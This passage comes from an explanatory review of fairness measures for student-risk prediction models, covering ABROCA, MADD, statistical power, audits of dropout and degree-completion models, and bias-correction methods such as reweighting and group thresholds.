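Suppose the developers subtract 10 percentage points from every risk score in group B. The students in the group keep their order, so the ROC curve does not move, ABROCA stays at 0.029, and an auditor who looked only at ABROCA would not notice the change. But with the threshold still at 40%, the model now flags 25% of group B instead of 50%, and it detects 50 of the group's 140 dropouts instead of 90. The scores are also no longer calibrated, since half of the group B students with a score of 40% drop out.

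### Dropout from online courses

Gardner and colleagues tried the measure on 44 massive open online courses. They rebuilt five dropout models from two earlier studies, trained them on about 3.1 million student records from earlier runs of the courses, and tested them on 1.1 million from the most recent runs. Each model used data from a student's first three weeks to predict whether they would last until the final week. The models did not take gender as an input. The researchers inferred gender from students' names to compare men with women, and left out anyone whose name was ambiguous.

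| Model | Inputs | Mean AUC | Mean ABROCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Activity, assignments, forum posts | 0.715 | 0.028 |
| Support vector machine | Activity | 0.693 | 0.031 |
| Logistic regression | Activity | 0.669 | 0.035 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | Activity | 0.653 | 0.035 |
| Naive Bayes | Activity, assignments, forum posts | 0.558 | 0.018 |

The most accurate model, the decision tree, also had a lower ABROCA than three of the other four. Across all courses and models, the correlation between AUC and ABROCA was only 0.029. Gardner and colleagues conclude that developers of such models do not face a strict trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

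The bottom row shows why ABROCA should be read alongside AUC. Naive Bayes, a simple probability model, had the lowest ABROCA but was barely better than guessing. Pure guessing would have an ABROCA of zero, because both groups' curves would be the diagonal. Gardner and colleagues note that a developer could reduce ABROCA to zero by adding randomness to the predictions.

They also found that ABROCA tended to be higher in courses where fewer than 45% of students were men, and in courses with a very large majority of men. The pattern was much the same for all five models. They took this as a sign that unbalanced training data leads to unequal performance whatever the algorithm, but later work on ABROCA suggests that chance is another possible cause.

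### MADD

Verger, Lallé and colleagues, in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, proposed a measure in 2023 that does not use outcomes at all. Their Model Absolute Density Distance (MADD) compares how a model distributes its predicted probabilities in each group. To calculate it, an auditor divides the range from 0 to 1 into *m* equal bins, finds the share of each group's students in each bin, and adds up the absolute differences:

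MADD = Σ |*d*_A,k − *d*_B,k|, summed over the bins *k* = 1 to *m*

Here *d*_A,k is the share of group A whose score falls in bin *k*. MADD is 0 if the shares match in every bin and 2 if the groups have no bin in common. Half of MADD is the share of one group that would have to change bins for the distributions to match.

In the example cohort, group A is split equally among scores of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and group B among scores of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The groups' shares differ only at 10% and 50%, by 0.25 at each, so MADD is 0.5. Subtracting 10 points from every score in group B makes the distributions identical and lowers MADD to 0. By this measure the adjusted model is perfectly fair, although it understates the risk of every student in group B and misses 90 of the group's 140 dropouts.

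In *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness*, Verger, Fan and colleagues (2024) explain that they designed MADD to measure independence, for settings where past injustice may have distorted the recorded outcomes. They say that a value of 0 means fairness only in the sense of independence, and they recommend a measure of separation where people accept that the groups' scores should differ. MADD is stricter than comparing flag rates at one threshold, because a value of 0 means that the groups have equal flag rates at every threshold that falls on the edge of a bin.

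The 2023 paper tested four kinds of model on two modules from OULAD, the Open University dataset. The models predicted whether students would pass, after the researchers had removed everyone who withdrew. These are the results for the social science module when the groups are students from more and less deprived areas:

| Model | MADD | ABROCA |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.85 | 0.03 |
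| Nearest neighbors | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Decision tree | 0.85 | 0.03 |

Logistic regression and the decision tree have the same ABROCA, but the two groups' scores barely overlap under logistic regression. Verger and colleagues conclude that similar predictive performance does not guarantee similar treatment. The example cohort shows how this can happen, since shifting one group's scores changes MADD but not ABROCA. The models' inputs included deprivation, and a logistic regression uses such an input to move a whole group's scores up or down together. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, Kim and Kim (2025) compared models of the same module with and without disability as an input. Leaving disability out reduced MADD from 0.59 to 0.32 and ABROCA from 0.10 to 0.02.

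MADD doesn't show which group has the lower scores, so Verger and colleagues plot the two distributions to find out. They call a difference between the groups' average scores "unequal treatment". In the science and technology module, every model except naive Bayes gave women a lower average chance of passing. They call it "stereotypical judgement" when a model gives many members of a group the same few scores.

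MADD does not depend on how far apart the groups' scores are, although Kim and Kim write that it captures the severity of discrimination. If group A's scores were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and group B's were 11%, 21%, 31% and 41%, bins one percentage point wide would give the maximum MADD of 2. A threshold of 40% would still flag a quarter of each group. The 2023 paper used bins of this width, but reports that widening them to as much as 10 points did not alter its results.

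Narrow bins also produce large MADD values by chance. If two groups of 500 students have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with no real difference between the groups, MADD will average about 0.5 with 100 bins and about 0.1 with five. The 2024 paper therefore calculates MADD for many bin widths and searches for a range over which it stays stable. Its theory suggests looking near or below a width of [(√*n*₀ + √*n*₁) ÷ √(*n*₀*n*₁)]^(2/3), where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the sizes of the groups. For two groups of 500, that width is 0.2, or five bins.

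### How large ABROCA can be by chance

ABROCA has a similar problem. Borchers and Baker simulated two groups for which a model had the same true AUC of 0.8. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the simulated students, calculated ABROCA on the other 20%, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. The true ABROCA was zero, but the median estimate was 0.08 with 100 test students, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000.

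In a finite sample, two groups' ROC curves will differ by chance even if the underlying curves are identical. ABROCA takes the absolute value of the gaps between the curves, so every gap adds to the total, whichever curve is on top. Errors in the difference in AUC can be positive or negative, and they average out to zero over many samples. With 100 test students, 97.5% of the simulated ABROCA values lay above about 0.03, so a researcher who used the spread of these values as a confidence interval would wrongly rule out zero.

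The distribution is also skewed, with a long tail of high values. Borchers and Baker found that the skew was worse when one group made up 90% of the students or one outcome made up 90% of the results, and worst when both were true. Dropout data are often imbalanced in these ways. This finding also casts some doubt on the link Gardner and colleagues found between gender balance and ABROCA, since an unbalanced course would tend to have a higher ABROCA even if the model worked equally well for men and women. The agreement among their five models is weak evidence against chance, because all five were tested on the same students. But most of their courses were far larger than the simulated samples, so chance may explain only part of the pattern.

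In the simulations, ABROCA converged to the difference in AUC as samples grew and the true AUCs moved apart, partly because no simulated groups had true curves that crossed. Auditors still have a problem, because ABROCA adds most to a simple comparison of AUCs when the AUCs are similar and the curves cross, which is also when random crossings inflate it most.

### A randomization test

An auditor therefore needs to know how large ABROCA would be if group membership made no difference. Borchers first looked for a standard distribution that could supply the answer. The normal, *t* and *F* distributions all fitted badly, and the Weibull distribution, which can accommodate skew, came closest but failed in the tails. Borchers therefore proposed a randomization test, which builds the comparison from the audit's own data:

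1. Calculate ABROCA for the two real groups in the test data.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random among the students, leaving each student's score and outcome as they are.
3. Calculate ABROCA for the two shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Find the share of shuffled values that exceed the real one. This is the *p*-value.

If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values exceed the real one, the auditor concludes that the model ranks students better in one group than in the other, at least over part of the curve. Shuffling also removes any difference between the groups in base rates or average scores, so the *p*-value is only approximate when those differ. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test to audit knowledge-tracing models, which predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly.

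### Statistical power

A test that rarely gives false alarms can still miss real differences. Its power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Borchers estimated power by simulating groups whose true AUCs differed by 0.02 to 0.20, running the randomization test on each simulated dataset, and counting how often the *p*-value fell below 0.05. Researchers commonly aim for a power of 80%.

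With 1,000 test students, 500 in each group, the test reached 80% power only when the true AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. That is a large difference. If the AUC is 0.8 in one group and 0.7 in the other, the model ranks 80 of every 100 pairs correctly in the first group and 70 in the second. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 test students. Researchers usually set aside about a fifth of their data for testing, so they would need about 10,000 students in all to have 2,000 for testing. Borchers notes that test sets in studies of higher education rarely exceed 2,000 students.

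Imbalance reduced power further. When 90% of the students belonged to one group, or 90% had the same outcome, power remained low even with a difference of 0.1 and 2,000 test students. If a tenth of 2,000 students belong to a minority group and a tenth of those drop out, the minority group's ROC curve depends on just 20 dropouts.

The test could not reliably detect the AUC difference in a cohort like the example either. The example's outcomes match the risk scores exactly, but in a real cohort of 800 with the same underlying risks, the difference between the two AUCs would have a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the true difference of 0.029. One year's results might show a gap of 0.07 and the next year's a small gap in favor of group B, with no change in the model.

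### When a study finds no difference

A study that finds no significant difference between groups has therefore not shown that its model is fair, because it may have had little chance of detecting a difference. Borchers observes that researchers who reported fair models typically did not consider power, citing as examples a study of grade prediction by Jiang and Pardos and one of tutoring software by Zambrano and colleagues. Their models may well be fair, but a small test set could easily produce a nonsignificant result even if they were not. Low power could also explain why some studies find bias and others, in apparently similar circumstances, do not.

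To support a claim of fairness, researchers have to rule out differences large enough to matter. They can decide in advance on the largest gap they would accept and check whether a confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that limit. An interval from −0.01 to 0.02 for the difference in AUC is good evidence that a model ranks both groups about equally well. An interval from −0.08 to 0.12 is consistent with equal performance and with a serious disadvantage for either group. Borchers sets no general limit for ABROCA, because the acceptable gap depends on what the school will do with the predictions and how much harm a mistake would cause.

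Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025), in *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, took this approach with dropout data. They estimated confidence intervals for measures of bias by bootstrapping, drawing many new samples from the existing data and recalculating the measures each time. Dang and colleagues point out that bootstrap intervals for ABROCA are biased upward near zero, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of a difference. They use shuffled labels to judge significance instead. The difference in AUC doesn't have this problem, but it can miss differences between ROC curves that cross.

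No method of analysis can make up for having too few students, so Borchers suggests combining data from several institutions, especially for minority groups and rare outcomes such as dropout. The shortage is worst for groups defined by a combination of traits, such as race and gender. Borchers and Baker note that researchers more often have hundreds of students than thousands when studying these groups.

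## What audits of student models have found, and what corrections achieved

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) note in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* that researchers who audit student models nearly always find a difference between groups. It is less clear whom these differences harm and whether developers can remove them. Both depend on what a school does with the predictions. Some corrections have left more struggling students without help.

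### Race and college completion in the United States

Bird and colleagues built two models from the records of Virginia's community colleges. One used 5.2 million course enrollments to predict whether a student would earn at least a C. The other used the records of about 386,000 students to predict whether they would earn a degree or certificate within six years. Neither model took race as an input. In the test data, Black students earned at least a C in 69% of their courses and white students in 80%. A degree or certificate was earned by 22% of Black students and 39% of white students.

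The audit focused on calibration. If the colleges offered help in each course to the 30% of students with the lowest predicted chance of success, 54% of the selected white students would succeed without it, compared with 47% of the selected Black students. To measure how this gap affects who gets help, Bird and colleagues simulated swapping the selected white student with the highest predicted chance for the unselected Black student with the lowest. They repeated this until both selected groups had the same actual success rate. When help went to the 10% of students with the lowest predicted chance, the swaps increased the number of Black students selected by 23% and reduced the number of white students selected by 14%. A college could not select students this way in practice, because it would need to know their outcomes in advance.

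In the degree model, the swaps added only 4.4% more Black students to the riskiest half of students, but the effect was nearly four times as large for the riskiest tenth. An audit at one threshold could therefore miss most of the problem at another.

The course model detected 52% of the white students who went on to do badly and about 60% of the Black students who did. Several earlier studies had concluded from such error rates that models exaggerate Black students' risk. But a model can produce these rates even if it understates that risk, because more Black students have high risk scores, so any threshold catches a larger share of those who will struggle. When flagged students get tutoring, calibration matters more than error rates for students near the threshold, because it determines whether a white student gets a place ahead of a Black student who is more likely to fail.

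Bird and colleagues then looked for the cause of the calibration gap. Building separate models for popular courses did not shrink it, and neither did training on equal numbers of Black and other students. Adding race as an input helped the course model but not the degree model. The clearest evidence came from first-term students, who have no college record yet. The gap was more than twice as large among them as among returning students, and Black students were more likely to be in their first term. Bird and colleagues suggest collecting more information about new students, such as high school transcripts.

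*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) used a national survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. Its models predicted which students at four-year colleges would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high school graduation. The paper treated earning the degree as the positive outcome, so the table converts its results for one model, a random forest, to the terms used here.

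| Group | Earned no degree | Flagged | False-flag rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 44% | 40% | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 39% | 21% | 28% |
| White | 28% | 16% | 12% | 65% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 27% | 11% | 6% | 73% |

Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, which is true among students who earned a degree. Across all students, however, these figures imply that the model was correct for roughly three-quarters of each group, and that the kind of error it made differed between groups. A college that used the model for admissions would wrongly turn away Black and Hispanic applicants more often. A college that used it to offer support would overlook about two-thirds of the white students and three-quarters of the Asian students who left without a degree. Gándara and colleagues similarly note that false flags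 could direct more support to Black and Hispanic students, but could also lead staff to expect less of them.

### Correcting the data, the training or the output

Developers can intervene by changing the training data, changing how the model learns from it, or adjusting the model's predictions afterwards.

Reweighting is a common way to change the data. It leaves every record as it is but makes some students count for more in training:

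weight = Pr(*G*) × Pr(*Y*) ÷ Pr(*G* and *Y*)

The numerator is the share of students who would have that group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. In the example cohort, half the students are in group A, 30% of all students drop out, and group A's dropouts make up 12.5% of the cohort. Each of those dropouts gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.125 = 1.2. Dropouts in group B get 0.86, students who stay in group A get 0.93, and students who stay in group B get 1.08. With these weights, each group has a dropout rate of 30%.

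This would barely change the score model. If the developers retrained it to match the weighted dropout rate at each recorded score, its risk scores would be 12.5%, 20%, 30%, 41% and 44%, instead of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. With a threshold of 40%, it would flag the same students, and ABROCA would stay the same because the order of the scores would not change.

The disparate impact remover makes a larger change to the data, shifting the values of each feature until every group has the same distribution. In the cohort, that means adding ten points to every recorded score in group B. The retrained model would satisfy independence but, like the model with ten points subtracted from group B's risk scores, would miss most of that group's dropouts.

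Gándara and colleagues tried both methods, along with two that build a fairness requirement into training. Reweighting had little effect. The remover reduced the gaps, especially for Black students. The most effective correction was exponentiated gradient reduction, which repeatedly retrains the model with new weights to shrink a chosen gap, but no method eliminated the gaps. The methods also required the researchers to sort students into two categories, so they put white and Asian students in one and everyone else in the other. A correction could therefore close the overall gap without closing it for each group.

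Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, tested four corrections on 25,690 students from OULAD. They counted withdrawal as failure, and their logistic regression predicted the result correctly for 75% of students. Among students who passed, the uncorrected model correctly predicted success more often for women than for men, for younger students than for older ones, and for students without a disability than for those with one. The remover narrowed these gaps with little loss of accuracy. Leaving deprivation out of the inputs narrowed the gap between students from richer and poorer areas, also with little loss of accuracy. A method that adjusts scores after training to equalize error rates lowered accuracy and widened the gaps by age, deprivation and disability.

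Opoku and colleagues chose their main measure so that struggling students in every group would have the same chance of getting help. But they treated passing as the positive outcome, so the measure compares only students who passed. A model could do well on it while missing far more failing students in one group than in another. The inputs also included average scores and total clicks, which are complete only when the course ends, so the results may not carry over to a warning system that has to work in the first few weeks.

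*Balancing Act* (Cheng, Pei and Liu, 2025) used background information and online practice records to give early warning of which high school students would score below 3 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement Statistics exam. To balance the training data, the researchers duplicated the records of randomly chosen students from the smaller racial group, those who were neither white nor Asian. This raised accuracy but widened the gap between the groups in how often students were flagged as at risk. Adjusting the thresholds afterwards narrowed that gap, though the gap in precision grew somewhat. Removing race from the inputs changed little.

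Cheng and colleagues' study is too small to support much. It had 215 students from seven Indiana schools, about 25 of them in the smaller group. The study held out a quarter of the data for testing, so the original comparison by race depended on about six of those 25 students. The significance tests treated the four algorithms as the sample, so a low *p*-value means that the algorithms behaved alike on these students and is little evidence about other students. The researchers also seem to have duplicated students' records before dividing the data. If so, copies of the same record could be in both the training and test sets, which would exaggerate the gain in accuracy. On the original data, the models that used the first assignment detected only 32% of the students who later scored below 3.

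### Knowledge tracing

Knowledge-tracing models estimate the chance that a student using a tutoring program will answer the next question correctly, based on the topics of earlier questions and whether the student got them right. The program can use that estimate to choose the next exercise or to decide that the student has mastered a skill. If the estimate is too high, the student may move on too soon, and if it is too low, the student gets practice they don't need.

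Most earlier fairness audits in this area examined Bayesian knowledge tracing, an older statistical method. In September 2026, Dang and colleagues audited four deep-learning models that have largely replaced it:

- DKT keeps a running summary of the student's past answers.
- DKVMN stores its estimates in a memory with separate slots for different concepts.
- SAKT looks back over past answers and gives most weight to the relevant ones.
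- AKT does the same with less weight on older answers, and also learns how difficult each individual question is.

The larger of the two datasets came from Eedi, a mathematics learning platform, and contained 15.9 million answers from 118,971 students. The measure of family income used to compare students was eligibility for free school meals or the pupil premium, which is extra British school funding for disadvantaged pupils. The other dataset, OULAD, contained 166,875 assessment results from 19,822 students.

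| Model | Eedi: AUC | Eedi: ABROCA by income | Eedi: ABROCA by sex | OULAD: AUC | OULAD: ABROCA by sex | OULAD: ABROCA by area deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.840 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.841 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.839 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

On Eedi, all four models ranked answers less well for poorer students, and the difference was far larger than chance would explain. Differences by sex were negligible. On OULAD, the models performed worse for women, while area deprivation made no detectable difference. The difference by sex remained significant for three of the four models after Dang and colleagues corrected for having run 44 tests.

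The OULAD results also depend on the mark at which a submission counts as correct. The university's pass mark is 40, but about 96% of submissions reach it, so Dang and colleagues used 70. When they repeated the audit with a mark of 60, the difference by sex was no longer significant for any model. With a mark of 40, it was significant and about twice as large as at 70, and a difference by area deprivation also appeared.

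AKT was the most accurate model on Eedi and had the largest income gap. Dang and colleagues traced both to the difficulty values it learns for individual questions. When they removed those values, AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766 and ABROCA from 0.023 to 0.018, about the same as in the other models. Retraining AKT from different random starting points hardly changed its AUC or ABROCA. In Gardner and colleagues' study of online courses, by contrast, the most accurate dropout model had one of the smaller gaps.

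AKT's overall AUC was more than 0.04 higher than DKT's, while the gap between richer and poorer students was only 0.005 wider. Poorer students almost certainly got better predictions from AKT than from any of the other models, but gained slightly less than richer students did. Dang and colleagues' claim that disadvantaged students "pay part of the bill" for AKT's accuracy therefore seems too strong. Going back to a simpler model, which they list among a school's options after a failed audit, would narrow the gap by making predictions worse for both groups.

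They also tested two corrections, reweighting and adversarial training. Adversarial training adds another network that is trained to predict the student's group from the main model's internal calculations. The main model learns to predict answers while making those group predictions fail, so that its calculations carry as little information about group membership as possible. A setting controls how much weight the second goal gets.

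Neither method usefully reduced ABROCA. It changed by no more than 0.0015 in all but one case, even though adversarial training at full strength left the second network doing no better than chance. The exception was AKT on OULAD, where adversarial training cut ABROCA by sex from 0.019 to 0.004 but also cut AUC from 0.839 to 0.711. Weaker settings barely changed either measure, so there was no useful compromise. Dang and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes from noisier or sparser data on some groups, and neither correction adds information about those students.

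### Whether a gap of 0.02 matters

AUC was 0.018 to 0.023 lower for poorer students on Eedi, or about two fewer correctly ordered pairs in every 100. Dang and colleagues call gaps of this size small in absolute terms and do not claim that the gaps harm students.

The difference is larger once a program applies a threshold. With a threshold of 50% for predicting a right answer, the larger of the two gaps in error rates was about 9 percentage points in every model, partly because poorer students got fewer answers right (53% compared with 60%). Dang and colleagues prefer ABROCA because the threshold measure barely distinguishes the four models. That is a good reason to use ABROCA to choose between models, but the program's threshold still affects the students who use it.

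An average can also hide larger gaps in particular skills. Dang and colleagues calculated AKT's income gap separately for 195 skills. The median ABROCA was 0.029, compared with 0.018 when they shuffled the group labels, and the highest was 0.122. They found significant gaps in 39 skills but treat that as an upper limit, because the test did not account for many answers coming from the same student. Missing data also limited the audit, since 71% of Eedi students had no recorded income status.

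### Six corrections to a college's risk scores

Many colleges buy their early-warning systems and cannot retrain them. Colleges can still audit these systems because, as Bird and colleagues point out, most of the necessary calculations require only scores and outcomes. Correcting the systems is harder. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six correction methods that a college could apply without access to the model.

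The researchers used 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario. Since they could not experiment on the vendor's system, they built a similar model to predict which students would complete their programs on time, then treated it as a black box. They tested the corrections on 42,138 students. They use "positive" to mean predicted success, so the table converts their rates to the terms used here. Each cell gives the figure for women, then for men.

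| Correction | What it does | Flagged | False-flag rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 12% / 23% | 3% / 7% | 56% / 41% |
| GetFair | Chooses a new threshold for everyone | 10% / 20% | 2% / 5% | 61% / 45% |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalibrates the scores within each group | 12% / 23% | 3% / 7% | 56% / 41% |
| Reject option | Changes uncertain predictions according to group | 16% / 28% | 6% / 11% | 50% / 34% |
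| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions with a high estimated bias | 4% / 9% | 0.2% / 0.5% | 84% / 73% |
| Bias mitigation | Reverses predictions that seem to depend on group | 12% / 23% | 3% / 7% | 56% / 41% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a threshold for each group to reach a shared flag rate | 51% / 52% | 41% / 37% | 12% / 12% |

Before any correction, the model missed a larger share of non-completers among women than among men. The published rates imply that 22% of all women and 31% of all men did not complete, compared with about 78% of flagged women and 79% of flagged men. Because flags were nearly equally accurate for both sexes but non-completion rates differed, Chouldechova's equation predicts this kind of difference in miss rates.

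Modification with bias scores was set to bring the groups' false-flag rates within five percentage points of each other, and it did so by removing most of the flags. Women and men who completed were then flagged at almost the same rate, but the miss rate rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. The method changed 4,842 predictions. The rates imply that about 3,400 of those changes removed a flag from a student who did not complete, and about 1,450 removed one from a student who did. McConvey and colleagues call this kind of result "fairness theatre", because the college's fairness figures improve while more struggling students go unnoticed.

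The gap between women and men was already within the five-point target. The drastic change was probably due to a third category, "unknown gender", which combined non-binary students with those whose gender was missing. This category had only 154 members in the full data and 42 in the test set. The model wrongly flagged a third of those who succeeded (6 of 18 students). A gap based on so few people is very uncertain, yet correcting it seems to have changed the predictions for thousands of others.

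Group-balanced conformal prediction equalized the flag rates but flagged about half of all students. Without correction, the model flagged roughly 8 to 25% of students, depending on the group, a range McConvey and colleagues consider typical of what advisers can handle. If half of students were flagged at a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. But the researchers chose the 50% target. Group thresholds could also equalize flag rates at 15%, so this result does not show that independence would overload advisers. If the help were a reminder email, a method that flagged half of students but missed only 12% of future dropouts might be a good choice.

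Two other methods, the reject option and bias mitigation, mistakenly treated international students as disadvantaged. The model originally flagged 8% of them and 24% of domestic students. Both methods favor a disadvantaged group, and the researchers' versions simply chose the smallest one. International students were the smaller group, so the methods raised predictions of success for them even further. Bias mitigation reversed 706 predictions, all for international students, which halved the group's flag rate to 4% and raised its miss rate from 56% to 77%.

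McConvey and colleagues reran both methods, this time treating the group with the most flags as disadvantaged. The reject option narrowed the gap in flag rates from 16 to about 9 points, but the miss rate for domestic students rose from 44% to 50%. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because the researchers had designed their version to correct for a minority group.

Choosing the right group would still have left a problem, because these methods treat a prediction of success as the favorable result. That makes sense for a loan or a job, but in student support, students get help when they are flagged as unlikely to complete. The uncorrected model missed 56% of the international students who did not complete and 44% of the domestic ones, so on that measure international students were already worse off. A correction that "favored" them took flags away when they needed more.

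The study by McConvey and colleagues covers one college and has no usable data on race, disability or family income. They could not check whether their model's predictions resemble the vendor's, and they do not expect the exact rates to hold elsewhere. They also count a transfer to another college as a failure. Some of the corrections are adaptations of published methods, so the original methods may not fail in the same way. Regardless of these limitations, any model would carry the risk of choosing the wrong group or the wrong favorable outcome.

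### The cost in accuracy

Corrections often reduce overall accuracy only slightly. In Gándara and colleagues' study, most of them lowered it by only 1 to 2%. The meta fair classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points, a surprising result that needs replication because a fairness requirement normally lowers accuracy or leaves it unchanged. In Ontario, four of the six methods kept accuracy within half a point of the original, but they also left most predictions unchanged.

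Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much a correction worsens predictions, because it treats failing to flag a student who will not complete and needlessly flagging one who will as equally bad. The Ontario model was right about 84% of students, and modification with bias scores reduced this to 79%. About 74% of students completed their programs, so a college could reach 74% accuracy by flagging nobody, and the correction removed about half of the model's advantage over that baseline. The published rates for group-balanced conformal prediction imply an accuracy of about 68%, lower than that of flagging nobody, although it detected 88% of the students who did not complete.

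## Treating similar students similarly

Statistical criteria compare group rates, so a model can satisfy one of them while giving two nearly identical students very different predictions. Similarity-based definitions compare pairs of students instead. The simplest excludes the protected attribute from the model's inputs. Individual fairness goes further and limits how much the predictions for any two students may differ, based on how similar the students are. This requires a measure of similarity, and people who agree that similar students deserve similar treatment can still disagree about which students are similar.

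### Leaving out the protected attribute

Fairness through unawareness means leaving the protected attribute out of the model's inputs. Kizilcec and Lee classify it as a similarity-based notion of fairness. A model without access to students' gender must give the same prediction to a man and a woman whose other records match. It also avoids the appearance of disparate treatment, because its rule does not use gender.

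The score model in the example cohort is unaware in this sense because it receives only the recorded score, yet it flags 50% of group B and 25% of group A. The recorded score is a proxy, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. Every student who scored 40 is in group B, every student who scored 80 is in group A, and the students at each score in between are split evenly between the groups. Someone who guessed students' groups from their scores would be correct for 500 of the 800 students, compared with about 400 by tossing a coin.

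Real records usually contain many weak proxies. Kizilcec and Lee explain that a dropout model can behave as though it had students' gender if several of its features are each slightly correlated with gender. Free text can reveal even more. *FairAIED* (Chinta, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of fairness in educational AI, describes a classifier that accurately identified applicants' gender and household income level from their admissions essays alone.

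Adding group membership to the score model would not change its predictions, because students with the same recorded score drop out at the same rate in both groups. A protected attribute improves predictions only when the other features relate to the outcome differently in each group.

### Models with and without protected attributes

Suppose poorer schooling lowered group B's recorded scores but did not affect its chances of dropping out, so every student's risk was 90 minus their underlying preparation. A recorded score of 70 would then mean a 20% risk in group A and a 10% risk in group B. A model without access to group membership would give all 200 of these students a 15% risk.

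If a college used that model to admit the 200 applicants with the lowest predicted risk, it would take the 100 students who scored 80, all from group A, and fill the other 100 places by lottery from those who scored 70. It would admit about 150 students from group A and 50 from group B, and about 25 of them would drop out. If the model also used group membership as an input, the college would admit the 200 students whose risk really is 10%, 100 from each group, and only 20 would drop out.

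Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, report the same pattern in an example from college admissions, where including race can increase both equity and efficiency. According to Kizilcec and Lee, including race made the predictions of college success more accurate and led the model to predict success for a larger share of Black applicants. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues conclude that a college that cares about fairness should still make the most accurate predictions it can, then address fairness in how it uses them, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. In 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so an American college that included race in an admissions model would now face serious legal obstacles.

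The evidence on predicting grades and dropout is mixed. In 2020, Yu and others predicted performance in college courses from the records of a learning management system, the software students use to read materials and submit work. Kizilcec and Lee report that adding demographic information made those predictions more accurate. The 2020 study also found that models based on students' characteristics at entry tended to predict lower grades for underrepresented groups.

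Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, ran a much larger test at one of the biggest public universities in the United States. They used the first-term records of 93,457 residential students and 24,198 fully online students to predict who would not return the following fall. One version of each model had 58 features. The other left out four of them: gender, high financial need, being the first in the family to attend college, and belonging to an underrepresented minority (neither white nor Asian). They trained the models on earlier cohorts and tested them on students who entered in fall 2018.

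| | Online, with attributes | Online, without | Residential, with attributes | Residential, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 75.6% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Detection rate | 67.3% | 67.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| False-flag rate | 17.6% | 17.7% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the gaps between groups were about the same with and without the attributes. Looking for an explanation, Yu and colleagues found that the four attributes were poor predictors of dropout at this university, even in combination. Proxies explained less than one might expect, since gender was the only attribute that a model could plausibly infer from the other features.

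Including the attributes did slightly change how the models ranked students by risk. Among the 6,939 online students in the test, those with high financial need moved down an average of 60 places, toward lower predicted risk, and those with low need moved up 105. High-need students dropped out more often (46% compared with 41%), so Yu and colleagues regard the shift as a small step against existing inequality and recommend including the attributes. But if advisers call the students ranked as most at risk, the shift makes high-need students less likely to get help. The shift would still be correct if the model without the attributes had overestimated their risk. Yu and colleagues did not test this, because they compared accuracy and error rates but not calibration.

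Earlier audits also had mixed results. Adding race improved one of the two Virginia community college models but not the other, while leaving disability out of a model of Open University students narrowed the gaps between groups. Kizilcec and Lee conclude that the merits of unawareness "may be mostly symbolic". A school that removes the attribute from its model will probably see little change, and it will still need to keep the attribute on file to check whether the model treats groups differently.

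### Individual fairness

Unawareness guarantees equal predictions only to students whose other records match exactly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a requirement that covers every pair of students. It starts from a similarity metric, *d*(*i*, *j*), which gives the distance between students *i* and *j* for the task at hand. A distance of zero means that no difference between them matters for this task. The model *M* gives each student a probability for each possible outcome, and *D* is the distance between two students' probabilities. The model is individually fair if, for every pair:

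*D*(*M*(*i*), *M*(*j*)) ≤ *d*(*i*, *j*)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It limits how quickly predictions can change as students become less alike. Two students at distance zero must have identical probabilities, and the probabilities for two students at distance 0.1 can differ by at most 0.1. The condition sets no minimum difference, so a model may treat very different students the same.

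*D* can be calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two students' probabilities. When there are only two outcomes, this is the difference between the two students' chances of a given outcome. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives the example of two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores, one of whom comes from a less wealthy family. Wealth should not affect admission, so the metric excludes it and puts them 0.01 apart. An algorithm that gives one a score of 0.9 and the other 0.7 violates the condition, because the difference in scores, 0.2, is more than 0.01.

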